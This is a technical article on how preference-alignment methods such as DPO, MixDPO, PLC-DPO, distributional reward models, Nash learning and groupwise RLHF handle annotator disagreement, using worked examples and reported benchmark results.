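The main experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on MultiPref and tested it on 200 agreed and 200 contested pairs. AUROC here is the chance that a contested pair gets a prediction closer to 50% than an agreed pair does. SimPO is a variant of DPO with a uniform margin and no reference model.

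| Model | Accuracy, agreed pairs | Deviation score, contested pairs | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 72.5% | 0.920 | 0.726 |
| DPO, majority labels | 79.5% | 0.900 | 0.751 |
| SimPO, majority labels | 89.5% | 0.597 | 0.746 |
| FGD-Align | 90.0% | 0.921 | 0.812 |

The rise in AUROC is the best evidence for the method, since it means the model separates contested from agreed pairs more reliably. But the experiment has no condition that uses the plain vote share as the target, so the benefit could come from soft labels in general. In a separate test with labels from four language models, DPO's accuracy was 78.5% with majority labels and 85.5% with labels from the new formula. Adding soft targets raised it to 90.0%, so most of the improvement came from choosing the winner differently.

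### Is 50% the right prediction?

The deviation score in the table is

deviation score = 1 − average of |P − 0.5|

where P is the predicted share for one of the responses. (The paper gives its range as 0 to 1, but it cannot fall below 0.5.) A model gets a perfect score by predicting 50% for every contested pair. For a pair that splits people 70 to 30, this penalizes the correct prediction. The next table compares it with the average logistic loss over individual votes, where lower is better.

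| Predicted share for the majority's choice | Deviation score | Loss per vote |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 0.693 |
| 70% (correct) | 0.8 | 0.611 |
| 30% | 0.8 | 0.950 |
| 90% | 0.6 | 0.765 |

The deviation score gives the correct prediction and its mirror image the same score, even though the mirror image gets the majority wrong. It also gives good scores to models that have learned nothing about contested pairs. The Qwen model, for example, scored 0.920 before any preference training. The loss on individual votes has neither problem, and a developer can calculate it using labels from a few annotators per pair, kept out of training.

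One advantage of a prediction near 50% is that its small reward gap can preserve the 6 to 4 split. At λ = 0.1, the gap that does so corresponds to a predicted share of 51%. But the right gap depends on λ and on the vote share. At exactly 50%, the model keeps its starting odds.

Pan and colleagues also used entropy to measure how varied the responses to contested prompts were. It was 6.66 before training, 6.87 for their model, 5.75 after DPO and 1.33 after SimPO. Entropy is more relevant than the deviation score because it measures the text users would see, but it doesn't show whether the varied answers include the kinds that each side wants.

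### Weights

Multiplying a pair's loss by a weight w also multiplies its slope by w, giving w × (σ(d) − p). The slope is still zero at the same gap, so a weight, unlike a margin, cannot change the best prediction for an isolated pair with pooled labels.

With majority labels, no finite gap is best, and the weight sets how fast the gap grows. In the idealized run used earlier to compare margins, training stops when an ordinary pair reaches a gap of 3. The same values, 0.2 for the length pair and 0.8 for the arithmetic pair, have very different effects as margins and as weights:

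| | Length pair | Arithmetic pair |
|---|---|---|
| True vote share | 60% | 90% |
| Majority label, no margin or weight | 95% | 95% |
| Majority label, vote-split margin | 96% | 98% |
| Majority label, vote-split weight | 80% | 94% |

Weights come much closer to the truth here, although longer training would push these predictions towards 100% as well.

A developer can also weight each label by how strongly the annotator feels. If the six who prefer the short answer each have a weight of 1 and the four who prefer the long one each have a weight of 3, the vote is in effect 6 to 12 and the long answer wins. The two-to-one limit on strength margins doesn't apply to weights, so one person in ten can outvote the rest if given a large enough weight.

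When pairs share parameters, the weight on one pair changes the predictions for others. Suppose a reward model has only one adjustable number, the advantage of a short answer over a long one, and applies it to both the necklace prompt and a request for a travel itinerary. On the itinerary, 20% of people prefer the short answer. With pooled labels, the best prediction is the weighted average of the two vote shares:

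| Treatment of the length pair | Predicted share for short, both prompts | Short answer at λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Same weight as the itinerary | 40% | 1 in 59 |
| Vote-split weights, 0.2 against 0.6 | 30% | 1 in 4,800 |
| Discarded | 20% | 1 in a million |

Reducing the weight of the contested pair makes the prediction for that pair worse. The right response is to give the model a way to treat the two prompts differently, but a lower weight on the length pair reduces the pressure to learn that distinction.

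*MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) lets preference strength vary without asking annotators to report it. It replaces the fixed λ in DPO's reward gap with a random quantity and learns that quantity's distribution during training. A large value represents someone who chooses decisively, and a value near zero represents someone who chooses almost at random. The loss uses the probability of the recorded choice, averaged over this distribution.

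The effect resembles a weight that depends on the model's current prediction. If the reward gap contradicts a label by 5 at λ = 0.1, plain DPO applies nearly its full correction. In one version of the method, the correction under the starting distribution is less than a third as strong, because the label might come from someone who barely cares.

All the values are positive, so the method assumes that everyone prefers the same response and differs only in how reliably they choose it. It would treat the four people who want a long necklace answer as people who prefer short answers but chose the long one by mistake. Imai and colleagues acknowledge that they model differences in the strength of preferences but not their direction.

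The experiments tested two distributions, log-normal and gamma, on three datasets. PRISM and Community Alignment were designed to capture diverse values, and Anthropic HH covers helpfulness and harmlessness. The table gives win rates against the model before preference training, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge.

| Dataset and model | DPO | Log-normal | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, Pythia 2.8B | 51.1% | 59.6% | 62.3% |
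| PRISM, Llama 3.2 1B | 65.0% | 67.6% | 67.9% |
| Community Alignment, Pythia 2.8B | 35.9% | 41.2% | 47.6% |
| Community Alignment, Llama 3.2 1B | 70.7% | 70.8% | 67.5% |
| Anthropic HH, Pythia 2.8B | 69.3% | 71.7% | 58.2% |
| Anthropic HH, Llama 3.2 1B | 71.6% | 73.8% | 54.9% |

The log-normal version matched or beat DPO in every comparison. The gamma version lost 11 and 17 points on Anthropic HH, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the method becomes ordinary DPO when preferences are uniform.

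On PRISM, both versions also widened the average difference in log probability between chosen and rejected responses for every demographic group. Imai and colleagues interpret this as better preservation of group preferences. But the difference can also widen because a model becomes more extreme, so the result doesn't show that each group gets a fair share of the answers.

### Discarded pairs

Discarding a contested pair is the same as giving it a weight of zero. The trained model still has to answer such prompts, and its answers depend on what it learned from the remaining pairs. In the itinerary example, six people in ten want a short necklace answer, but a model trained without their votes gives one about once in a million responses. If the remaining pairs had nothing to do with length, the length of the answer would depend on the starting model's habits instead.

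*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), whose method is also called MixDPO, examines discarding pairs that one AI judge rated nearly equal in quality. People do not necessarily disagree about such pairs. When the researchers trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on three subsets of UltraFeedback, results were best on the subset with the largest rating differences and worst on the one with the smallest. One suspected reason is that DPO can make both responses less probable when they are very similar.

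The researchers ran ordinary DPO on the clearer pairs, then trained the model to imitate the chosen response in each of the 7,387 closest pairs rather than discarding them. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 14.4%, compared with 9.4% for DPO on all pairs and 8.9% for a method that discards difficult pairs. On Arena-Hard, the new method did worse than both, scoring 16.6% against 20.4% for DPO and 20.5% for the discarding method. Its AlpacaEval 2 result also fell to 3.8% when the researchers treated about half of the dataset this way.

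Imitation could preserve the annotators' split on contested pairs. If a model is trained to imitate every annotator's choice on the length pair, its training data contain the short answer six times and the long one four times. The best-fitting model produces them in that proportion, and no λ magnifies the difference. Pang and colleagues did not test this, because their data have one chosen response per pair.

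### Majority votes compared with all the ratings

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares these options most directly. The researchers asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses to gender-related prompts on five-point scales, including one for toxicity. Each of the 1,761 responses had about three raters, who disagreed in roughly 85% of cases. The researchers combined the toxicity ratings in five ways, turned each set into preference pairs, and used DPO to train seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o mini scored the toxicity of the models' outputs from 0 to 1.

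| Ratings used in training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| All ratings, kept separate | −0.242 |
| Average rating, rounded | −0.229 |
| Most common rating | −0.158 |
| First rater only | −0.146 |
| Only responses with unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Keeping all the ratings reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did, and Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries a useful signal. But averaging also erases disagreement, since ratings of 1 and 5 become a 3, and it still achieved about 85% of that advantage over majority voting. So majority voting probably lost mostly information about degree. Three raters on a five-point scale often give three different ratings, and the study broke these ties at random, which may explain why majority voting did little better than using one rater.

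The poor result for unanimous ratings is also hard to interpret. That condition kept only about 260 responses, and the study doesn't report a control with an equally small random sample. Discarding 85% of the data would probably weaken training regardless of whether the raters agreed.

Lower toxicity is also a different goal from serving a divided population. In the same study, models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. A developer who judged by toxicity alone would prefer the women's ratings and would mark a model down for reflecting the men's views. The study did not measure which model either group preferred.

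### Treating dissent as error

*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) assumes that many labels are wrong or uninformative. During training, it compares the model's reward gap on each pair (chosen minus rejected) with a running average across pairs. A gap far above the average suggests that the label is correct, one far below it suggests that the label is reversed, and one near it suggests a tie. The method then mixes three losses accordingly: ordinary DPO, DPO with the label reversed, and a loss that pulls the gap towards zero. Because the method compares gaps with the average and not with zero, a label can look reversed even when its gap is slightly positive.

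Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, the method won 60.5% of comparisons with plain DPO, and the next-best method won 55.5%. On two fairly clean datasets, it did about as well as plain DPO, winning 50.0% and 50.9% of comparisons. After the researchers reversed 30% of the labels in each dataset, it won 72.3% and 69.5%. The method's ability to reverse labels itself was important to its success. In a test on a smaller model, the full method averaged 59.0%, a version that only gave uncertain pairs less weight averaged 53.4%, and a version that could not reverse labels averaged 51.6%.

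These results are a good reason to correct labels when errors are common. But this method cannot distinguish an error from a minority opinion, because both contradict what the model has learned from everyone else. If it reversed two of the four votes for the long necklace answer, the data would show an 8 to 2 majority for the short one, and those two votes would train the model against the preference of the people who cast them.

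Cho and colleagues tested whether their method detects human disagreement by applying a trained model to MultiPref. The average weight on the tie state was 0.081 for unanimous pairs, 0.090 for pairs on which annotators diverged, and 0.100 for pairs that most annotators called a tie. The order is sensible, but the difference of 0.009 between unanimous and contested pairs hardly changes how the method treats them. They also found that an independent reward model often contradicted the labels that the method classed as reversed. That reward model was also trained on preference data, so it may have the same majority bias.

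Minority-aware adaptive DPO, a 2025 method for image generators, likewise treats minority labels as probable errors and suppresses them. This is reasonable for the arithmetic pair, where anyone can check the answer, and for dissent that disappears when the same person answers again, but not for the length pair if the four annotators keep choosing the long answer. Hard factual questions need more care because the minority may be right, in which case suppressing its labels would teach the model a popular mistake. The developer needs an expert or a reliable source to settle these questions, rather than more votes.

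The harm done by a wrong label also depends on how many labels the pair has. With ten votes on the arithmetic pair, the misclick is almost harmless at λ = 0.1, because the other nine votes outweigh it. If the misclick is the pair's only label, training pushes the model towards the wrong answer unless similar pairs correct it. Preference datasets usually have only one label per pair. Label correction can help most in these cases, but the data can't show whether a suspicious label is a slip or the view of four people in ten. A developer could take the labels that the method scores highest for reversal, have several new annotators judge those pairs, and reverse only the labels that none of them supports.

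## Methods that keep the disagreement in what is learned

Margins, soft labels and weights all reduce the length pair to a single reward gap, which the next stage of training magnifies. A developer can instead track how widely opinions of each response vary, track who cast each vote, or train a model that gives more than one answer. Most of these approaches need more data than a list of winners, and some still give everyone the short answer.

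### Scores with a spread

An ordinary reward model gives each response one score, while a *distributional reward model* predicts a range of scores, meant to reflect the range of people's opinions. Zhang and colleagues built one that predicts a mean and a variance for each response. It predicts an annotator's label from the difference between a score drawn for the first response and one drawn for the second. A difference smaller than 0.5 counts as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference, and a larger one as a significant preference. Training adjusts the means and variances until the predicted shares of these labels match the annotators' labels.

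This requires graded labels from several annotators per pair. Suppose that, of the ten annotators of the length pair, five strongly prefer the short response, one slightly prefers it, one slightly prefers the long response and three strongly prefer the long response. The best-fitting distribution of the score difference has a mean of about 1.5 and a standard deviation of about 5.7. If the counts are instead 1, 5, 3 and 1, the mean is about 0.2 and the standard deviation about 1.3. An ordinary reward model would learn the same score difference in both cases, because the vote is 6 to 4 for the short response each time.

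Zhang and colleagues flag contested pairs by taking the difference between the two means and subtracting a multiple of the two standard deviations. This raised AUROC by about 0.16 on MultiPref, as reported earlier, though about a quarter of that gain only brings the model up to the level of guessing. The rating-distribution model, which gained as much on HelpSteer2, treats a response as divisive if ratings of 1 and 5 are both likely. An older mean-and-variance method, which ignores ties and the strength of preferences, reached an AUROC of only 0.549 on MultiPref and was much worse at predicting which response people chose.

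Detecting a split doesn't change what the language model learns. If the short and long answers start out equally likely and training uses only the mean scores, a mean difference of 1.5 with λ = 0.1 makes the short answer about three million times as likely as the long one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers remove the flagged pairs or treat them specially, but someone still has to decide how to treat them.

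Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, examine what happens when the only data are choices between two responses. Write r for a response's mean score and v for its variance. If scores follow a normal distribution, then

P(A preferred to B) = Φ( (r(A) − r(B)) / √(v(A) + v(B)) )

where Φ is the normal distribution's cumulative function. Multiplying every mean by 10 and every variance by 100 leaves this probability unchanged. For the length pair, a gap of 0.36 with variances of 1 fits the vote exactly as well as a gap of 3.6 with variances of 100. More comparisons cannot settle the matter, because the same rescaling works for all pairs at once. (Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by fixing the cut-offs for slight and significant preferences, since larger scores would then predict more significant ones.)

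Fang and colleagues fix the scale by adding two yes-or-no labels, called *anchors*, to each response. One records whether the response exceeds a low threshold, and the other whether it exceeds a high one. For a threshold t, the expected share of yes answers is Φ((r − t)/√v). The two thresholds give two equations, which are enough to solve for r and v.

Suppose the bars are at −1 and 1. If 90% of people think the short necklace answer clears the low bar and 50% think it clears the high one, its mean is 1 and its standard deviation is 1.6. If the figures for the long answer are 60% and 40%, its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 3.9. The model predicts that 59% of people prefer the short answer, which is close to the actual vote. The standard deviations also show that people disagree mostly about the long answer.

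In the experiments, however, the anchors came from models rather than people. The researchers scored each response with an existing reward model or a language model acting as a judge, and set the bars at fixed percentiles of the scores. One score per response contains no information about how people differ, so any such information still had to come from the votes.

The anchors improved accuracy in most tests. A 3-billion-parameter reward model trained on MultiPref reached 82.1% on RewardBench with anchors from the Skywork reward model, compared with 73.2% without anchors and 71.7% for a Bradley-Terry model with soft labels. But none of the baselines used the external scores, so the anchors may have helped mainly by transferring information from a stronger model. On a second benchmark, PPE-P, the Bradley-Terry model scored higher (59.3%) than a version with anchors from a DeepSeek judge (58.2%).

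Fang and colleagues also used the spread to choose responses, scoring each one by its mean minus a multiple of its standard deviation. A separate reward model gave higher scores to responses chosen this way. With the necklace figures above, subtracting one standard deviation puts the short answer at −0.6 and the long one at −3.9, so the method uses the disagreement it has recorded to avoid the answer people disagree about.

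### Who cast each vote

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) divides users into types, each with its own reward for every response, and aims for the highest average reward. The paper proves that anonymous labels cannot reveal which response has the highest average. The tied vote discussed under social distortion has the same problem, and the paper shows that it arises in any model where the chance of choosing a response varies continuously with the reward gap.

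They also argue for the average as the goal. Comparisons reveal each type's rewards only up to an added constant, so a rule for combining rewards should give the same ranking whatever the constants are, and only weighted sums do this. Take the length pair with equal stakes, where each side gets 0.8 from its favourite answer and 0.6 from the other. A rule that ranks answers by the utility of the worst-off user gives a tie at 0.6. Adding 0.5 to both utilities of the six users who prefer the short answer changes none of their choices, but the worst-off user now gets 0.6 from the short answer and 0.8 from the long one, so the rule picks the long one. This is a good argument against using such a rule on comparison data alone, but it doesn't show that caring about the worst-off is wrong.

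Their practical proposal only requires the data to show that the same person made two of the choices. Like repeated votes, these linked votes reveal the population average of q², where q is a person's chance of choosing the first response. Subtracting the square of the average of q gives the variance of q across people. The researchers train a network to predict joint choices from linked votes on different pairs, so nobody has to judge the same pair twice.

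The corrected version of DPO then predicts the vote share as

σ(d) + ½ × σ″(d) × V

where d is the average reward gap and V is the variance of individual gaps, which the method estimates by dividing the variance of q by the squared slope of the logistic curve. The second term accounts for the way disagreement pulls a vote towards 50%.

On the length pair, the correction favours the majority. If individual chances of choosing the short answer vary around 60% with a standard deviation of 14 points, the best gap rises from 0.405 to 0.44. The correction also doesn't account for cases where the four care more than the six, because a variance doesn't show which side feels more strongly.

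In an example from the paper, three equally common types of people judge summaries. One strongly prefers long summaries (rewards of 4 for long, 1 for medium and 0 for short), another has the reverse rewards, and the third slightly prefers medium (1 against 0 for the others). Short and long summaries each have an average reward of 1.33, and medium ones have 1. But medium wins 50.3% of the vote against each of the others, so DPO ranks it first. Solving for the corrected gaps keeps medium first and widens its lead from 0.013 to 0.022. In the paper's own simulation, which used three other types, the correction did shift the model towards the responses with the highest average reward, and multiplying the correction by more than the theory prescribes shifted the model further.

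With much richer data, Shirali and colleagues can recover the average exactly. They collect one vote from every type on each pair and train only on the pairs where all the votes agree. Suppose there are two equally common types, one with a reward gap of 1 in favour of the short necklace answer and the other with a gap of 2 in favour of the long one. Both choose the short answer with probability 0.73 × 0.12 = 0.087 and the long one with probability 0.27 × 0.88 = 0.237. The ratio of the first probability to the second is e⁻¹, and the exponent is the sum of the two reward gaps, 1 − 2 = −1. The odds when the types agree therefore depend on how strongly each type feels.

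They prove that with more than three types, any loss that trains the policy directly and finds the right answer in this way must discard every pair with a dissenting vote. Discarding contested pairs helps here because the unanimous ones are a carefully constructed sample. It would fail if people always voted the same way on a given pair, since opposed types would then never agree. In a test with three simulated types who preferred different lengths, DPO's agreement with the true average reward rose from 67.4% to 71.7%. To build the training set, the researchers redrew the votes on each pair until the types agreed, which would be expensive with real annotators.

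The recommended alternative is to train a reward model for each annotator type, average the scores and relabel the data. This uses every vote, but it requires knowing each annotator's type, and training and storing a model for each type. It also has the problem of comparing one person's scale with another's.

### Stated beliefs and individual biases

In *No Preference Left Behind*, Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024) aim to reproduce a group's mixture of opinions instead of averaging it. They first train a model with ordinary DPO on data containing more preferences for the common opinions than for the rare ones. During training, the reward gap between chosen and rejected responses grew for people with the most common opinion, but was negative and kept falling for people with the least common one.

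On the length pair, even a perfectly calibrated model has a gap of 0.405 for the six and −0.405 for the four, so a negative gap for the minority isn't a fault in itself. The distance between the model's mixture of opinions and the group's is stronger evidence. Yao and colleagues measured it on a scale where 0 is a perfect match. For a 2.8-billion-parameter model and survey answers from the United States, the distance was 0.122 after the model had learned to imitate the examples, and DPO increased it to 0.352.

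Group distributional preference optimization has the model state a belief before it answers. One part of the loss matches the probabilities of the beliefs to their shares in the group. The other part applies DPO to the response, given the belief. For the length pair, the beliefs might be "a quick answer is enough" and "this choice needs detail", with shares of 60% and 40%. Votes for the long answer then train the responses that follow the second belief and no longer compete with votes for the short answer. The KL weight λ doesn't magnify the split, because the first part of the loss, not DPO, sets the shares.

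In the survey test above, the method reduced the distance to 0.068. But GPT-4o judged that the response expressed the stated belief only 58% of the time, so an accurate mixture of beliefs doesn't guarantee an accurate mixture of answers. The method also requires the belief behind each preference. The tests used survey answers and film ratings, where people state their opinions, but with ordinary preference data someone would have to infer them. For the arithmetic pair, copying the shares would train the model to treat 112 as correct one time in ten, unless the developer overrides the target.

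*BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) records disagreement for the opposite purpose, to keep it out of the language model. The developer names an attribute, such as length, and the method gives each annotator a bias term that is added to the reward of responses with that attribute. A vote for a long answer from someone who nearly always prefers long answers then has less effect on the model.

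The votes show how the annotators' biases differ, but not their average size. If long answers gain 1 point of reward and every annotator's bias towards them falls by 1, the predicted votes stay the same. So the data can't show whether length is a quality people want or a bias they share. By default, the method treats the shared part as bias. On the length pair, it could attribute the whole gap of 0.405 to a shared bias towards short answers and leave the language model at its starting odds.

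On MultiPref, which identifies its 227 annotators, DPO lengthened a small model's answers by 96 tokens, and the bias terms removed about half of the increase. A version with a single shared bias produced almost the same policy as one with a term for each annotator. In a simulation with known biases, the individual terms correlated with the true values at 0.95 or more, but the language model isn't given information about who is asking, so it can't use them.

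In the same simulation, Ferrara and colleagues also tried the method of Chidambaram and colleagues, which learns hidden annotator types and trains a policy for each. It put 54 to 58 of the 60 annotators into a single type, although the simulation had three types of 20. Ferrara and colleagues used their own implementation on a small model, so the result is only a warning that knowing who voted doesn't guarantee a useful grouping.

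### Policies that mix answers

A developer can also compare whole policies by vote instead of giving each response a single score. *Nash learning from human feedback* does this with the maximal-lottery rule described earlier, and looks for a policy that no other allowed policy would beat. It needs only the vote share for each pair of responses, which a network can predict without annotator identities.

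Suppose the necklace prompt has a third response, which asks what the recipient usually wears. Of ten annotators, three rank the responses short, long, question; three rank them long, question, short; three rank them question, short, long; and one ranks them long, short, question. The short answer then beats the long one 6 to 4, the long one beats the question 7 to 3, and the question beats the short answer 6 to 4.

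Each response loses to another, so no policy that always gives the same one is safe. To find a safe mixture, write each result as a lead, the share of votes for minus the share against. The leads are 0.2 for short over long, 0.4 for long over question and 0.2 for question over short. In a three-way cycle, each response's probability is proportional to the lead between the other two:

| Response | Lead between the other two | Probability |
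|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.4 | 50% |
| Long | 0.2 | 25% |
| Question | 0.2 | 25% |

Against this mixture, the short answer's average lead is 0.25 × 0.2 − 0.25 × 0.2 = 0, and the other two responses also have an average lead of 0. Ranking by pooled labels would instead put the long answer first, because it wins 11 votes against the other two responses, while the short answer wins 10 and the question wins 9.

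The mixing comes from the cycle rather than from the disagreement. With only the short and long answers, the rule always gives the short one, as unpenalised RLHF does. A KL penalty softens this. For two responses, the penalised solution is

π(A) / π(B) = π₀(A) / π₀(B) × e^((2p − 1)/λ)

The exponent contains the lead, 2p − 1, where RLHF has the log-odds. From even starting odds, this gives:

| λ | Short answer, RLHF | Short answer, Nash | 102, RLHF | 102, Nash |
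|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 55% | 90% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 60% | 98.8% | 83% |
| 0.1 | 98.3% | 88% | over 99.99% | 99.97% |
| 0.05 | 99.97% | 98.2% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

At the same λ, Nash learning gives the minority's answer more often than RLHF does, but this is mainly an effect of scale, because a lead can't exceed 1. At λ = 0.5, Nash learning matches the 6 to 4 vote but gets 17 times 6 wrong one time in six. RLHF also matches the vote at λ = 1, and it gets that product wrong one time in ten.

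The better argument for Nash learning is its guarantee on average utility, which Gölz and colleagues prove. Finding an unbeatable policy is a game between two players with the same options, so neither can have an advantage. The solution therefore gets at least half the votes against every allowed policy, including the one with the highest average utility. By the straight-line bound from the discussion of distortion, a response that at least ties with another has at least 1/K of the other's average utility. The bound is linear in the utilities, so it also holds for averages over mixed policies. The Nash policy's distortion is therefore at most K, which is the best possible guarantee with one comparison per user.

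The proof also holds when both players must stay within a fixed KL distance of the starting model, so Nash learning avoids the exponential loss that can occur with RLHF. In the earlier example of that loss, Nash learning compares the two realistic responses directly and picks the one that 71% of people prefer.

K is a worst-case limit, so Nash learning doesn't necessarily do better on every prompt. When the four care much more, the unpenalised Nash policy still always gives the short necklace answer, which yields only two thirds of the available average utility.

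### Different answers for different groups

A single policy has to trade off the preferences of the six against those of the four. If the six use phones and the four use laptops, as in the earlier example, a developer could give each group its preferred answer. When the four care much more than the six, this raises average utility to 0.84, compared with 0.78 for the best single answer.

Training separately for each group works if the groups don't overlap. But users belong to many groups at once, and ten yes-or-no attributes produce up to 1,024 combinations, most with little data. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* solves this with groupwise learning from human feedback. Each group has a specialist with its own probabilities for the candidate answers, and a user gets a weighted mixture of the specialists for all the groups they belong to. After each comparison,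 those specialists shift probability from the rejected answer to the preferred one, and the specialists that do better than the mixture gain weight. The final policy averages the policies from every round.

With enough comparisons, no fixed mixture of answers beats the final policy by much within any group. The argument above then applies to each group, so each has a distortion of at most about K compared with the best single policy for that group. If a group's members share a favourite answer and the KL limit permits it, their distortion approaches 1. If the groups are unrelated to people's preferences, the guarantee is no better than for a single policy. Errors shrink as more users are sampled from each group, so the guarantee is weakest for small groups.

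The main test used ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. The researchers turned the ratings into utilities and simulated one comparison per person for training. They then measured distortion on other people's ratings, in six overlapping groups defined by characteristics such as age, gender and coffee expertise. A second test used six fixed answers to "Why is the sky blue?", which Claude Haiku 4.5 rated while playing 16 personas. The table shows the distortion for the worst-off group.

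| Policy | Coffee | Sky answers |
|---|---|---|
| Groupwise learning | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Same method, one group for everyone | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Equal mixture, no training | 1.12 | 1.74 |

Comparing the first two rows isolates the effect of using groups, which is large in both tests. In the coffee test, though, the untrained mixture did almost as well as groupwise learning, and training one policy for everyone made the worst-off group worse off. The equal mixture did badly on the sky answers partly because two of the six answers were false.

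The simulated people always chose the option they had rated higher, a setting in which K is infinite and the theory gives no guarantee. With noisier choices at β = 4, the coffee figures were 1.09 and 1.27, so the result doesn't depend on that setting. The researchers chose the coffee groups by judgment after they had already seen the data, which may have favoured groups that differ in taste. The method picks from a short list of answers to one prompt, so these tests don't show how it would work for a language model that writes its own answers.

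### Choosing at answer time

Disagreement can also enter after training, when the model has written several candidate answers and has to pick one. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, collect several ratings per candidate and choose the one with the highest

value = −(1/a) × log(average of e^(−a × rating))

where a sets how cautious the choice is. When a is near 0 this is the average rating, and as a grows it approaches the lowest one. The next table shows the result with a = 1 if the ten annotators rate a short, a medium and a long answer out of 10.

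| Answer | Ratings from the six | Ratings from the four | Average | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 8 | 6 | 7.2 | 6.7 |
| Medium | 7 | 7 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Long | 6 | 8 | 6.8 | 6.4 |

The rule picks the medium answer, which is nobody's favourite but has no low ratings. If the four instead rated the short answer 1 and the long one 9, and the six rated them 8 and 7, the long answer would win 7.4 to 1.9. So the rule takes account of strong feelings, provided people use the rating scale in the same way.

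In a human evaluation, choosing the candidate with the highest average gave an average rating of 7.56. A version of the method that picks the least disputed of the near-best candidates raised this to 8.08 and reduced the standard deviation between raters from 0.67 to 0.55. On the 20% of prompts with the most disagreement, it raised the average rating from 7.62 to 8.34.

A cautious rule should not get a higher average rating than a rule that picks the candidate with the highest average. It can here because the method chose candidates using ratings from one set of raters, and a different set judged the result. A candidate with a high average from a few raters may just have been lucky, particularly if its ratings vary a lot, so much of the benefit may come from handling small samples better. The researchers also identified the most disputed prompts by how much raters disagreed about the baseline's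 answers, so replacing those answers with any others would have produced some of the improvement on these prompts.

Nobody can collect human ratings for every answer a chatbot gives. Zou and colleagues therefore estimate disagreement by rewriting each candidate answer in several ways and measuring how much a reward model's score changes. The ranking of answers by this measure correlated with their ranking by human disagreement at 0.65, or 0.41 after accounting for length and average score. Sixteen rewrites added about 3% to the response time. The measure is good enough to find prompts that deserve attention, but it can't show who disagrees or why.

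### Where more labels are worth their cost

Most of these methods need extra labels, and a developer can't afford them for every pair. A label is useful only if it might change the model's answer, and its value depends on how much users would gain from the change. The most contested pairs are therefore not always the best ones to label. If annotators split evenly between two answers but nobody cares which one the model gives, disagreement is at its maximum, yet no label on that pair could make users better off.

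At β = 5, as shown earlier, the vote is enough to tell which answer has the higher average utility for the arithmetic pair but not for the length pair, so asking how strongly people feel is worthwhile only for the length pair. Suppose the developer thinks there is an 80% chance that the stakes are equal and a 20% chance that the four care much more, with the utilities used before. The expected utility is 0.68 if the model always gives the short answer and 0.70 if it always gives the long one. If the developer could find out first, it would be 0.73, a gain of about 0.03 each time someone asks such a question. The information is therefore worth collecting for common prompts but not for rare ones.

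The groupwise method applies a simpler version of this idea. Each comparison pairs an answer from the current policy with one drawn at random, so the method learns most about answers that users are likely to receive. With six candidate answers, this sampling needs a third as many comparisons as random pairs to meet the same error bound.

### Cost, privacy and the case for one answer

The easiest addition is to record which choices came from the same person, using a random identifier that the developer can delete after training. Most of the other methods need several graded labels per pair, a known type for each annotator, or extra models. This extra work is easiest to justify for prompts where disagreement is common and lasting. Those are also the prompts for which a small calibration set can show whether the extra labels reveal anything.

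Privacy is a more serious problem for methods that track people. Ferrara and colleagues recommend treating annotator identifiers, and the biases estimated from them, as personal data. Groupwise learning requires each user's group memberships both in training and whenever it answers, and the coffee groups included gender and whether people had children. For a preference about length, a developer can avoid collecting this information by letting users choose short or detailed answers in their settings. This also works for laptop users who like short answers, since the device rule would give them detailed ones.

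Giving different users different answers is harmless on questions of taste, but not when people need a shared standard. Shirali and colleagues name truth and safety as cases where one policy for everyone may be better. A system that learned which groups prefer to hear 112 would raise their satisfaction by misinforming them. The same objection applies to more plausible cases, such as groups with different views about a vaccine. None of these methods separates questions of fact from questions of taste, so the developer has to do that before using them.

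Random mixtures have another drawback, even for questions of taste. When the stakes are equal, matching the 6 to 4 vote serves users slightly worse on average than always giving the short answer about the necklace, as calculated earlier. The mixture is fairer to the four in the minority, who otherwise never get the answer they want. It is easiest to defend when the minority has more at stake and the model can't learn what the user wants. If the model can find out, even by offering more detail at the end of a short answer, it doesn't need to choose at random.
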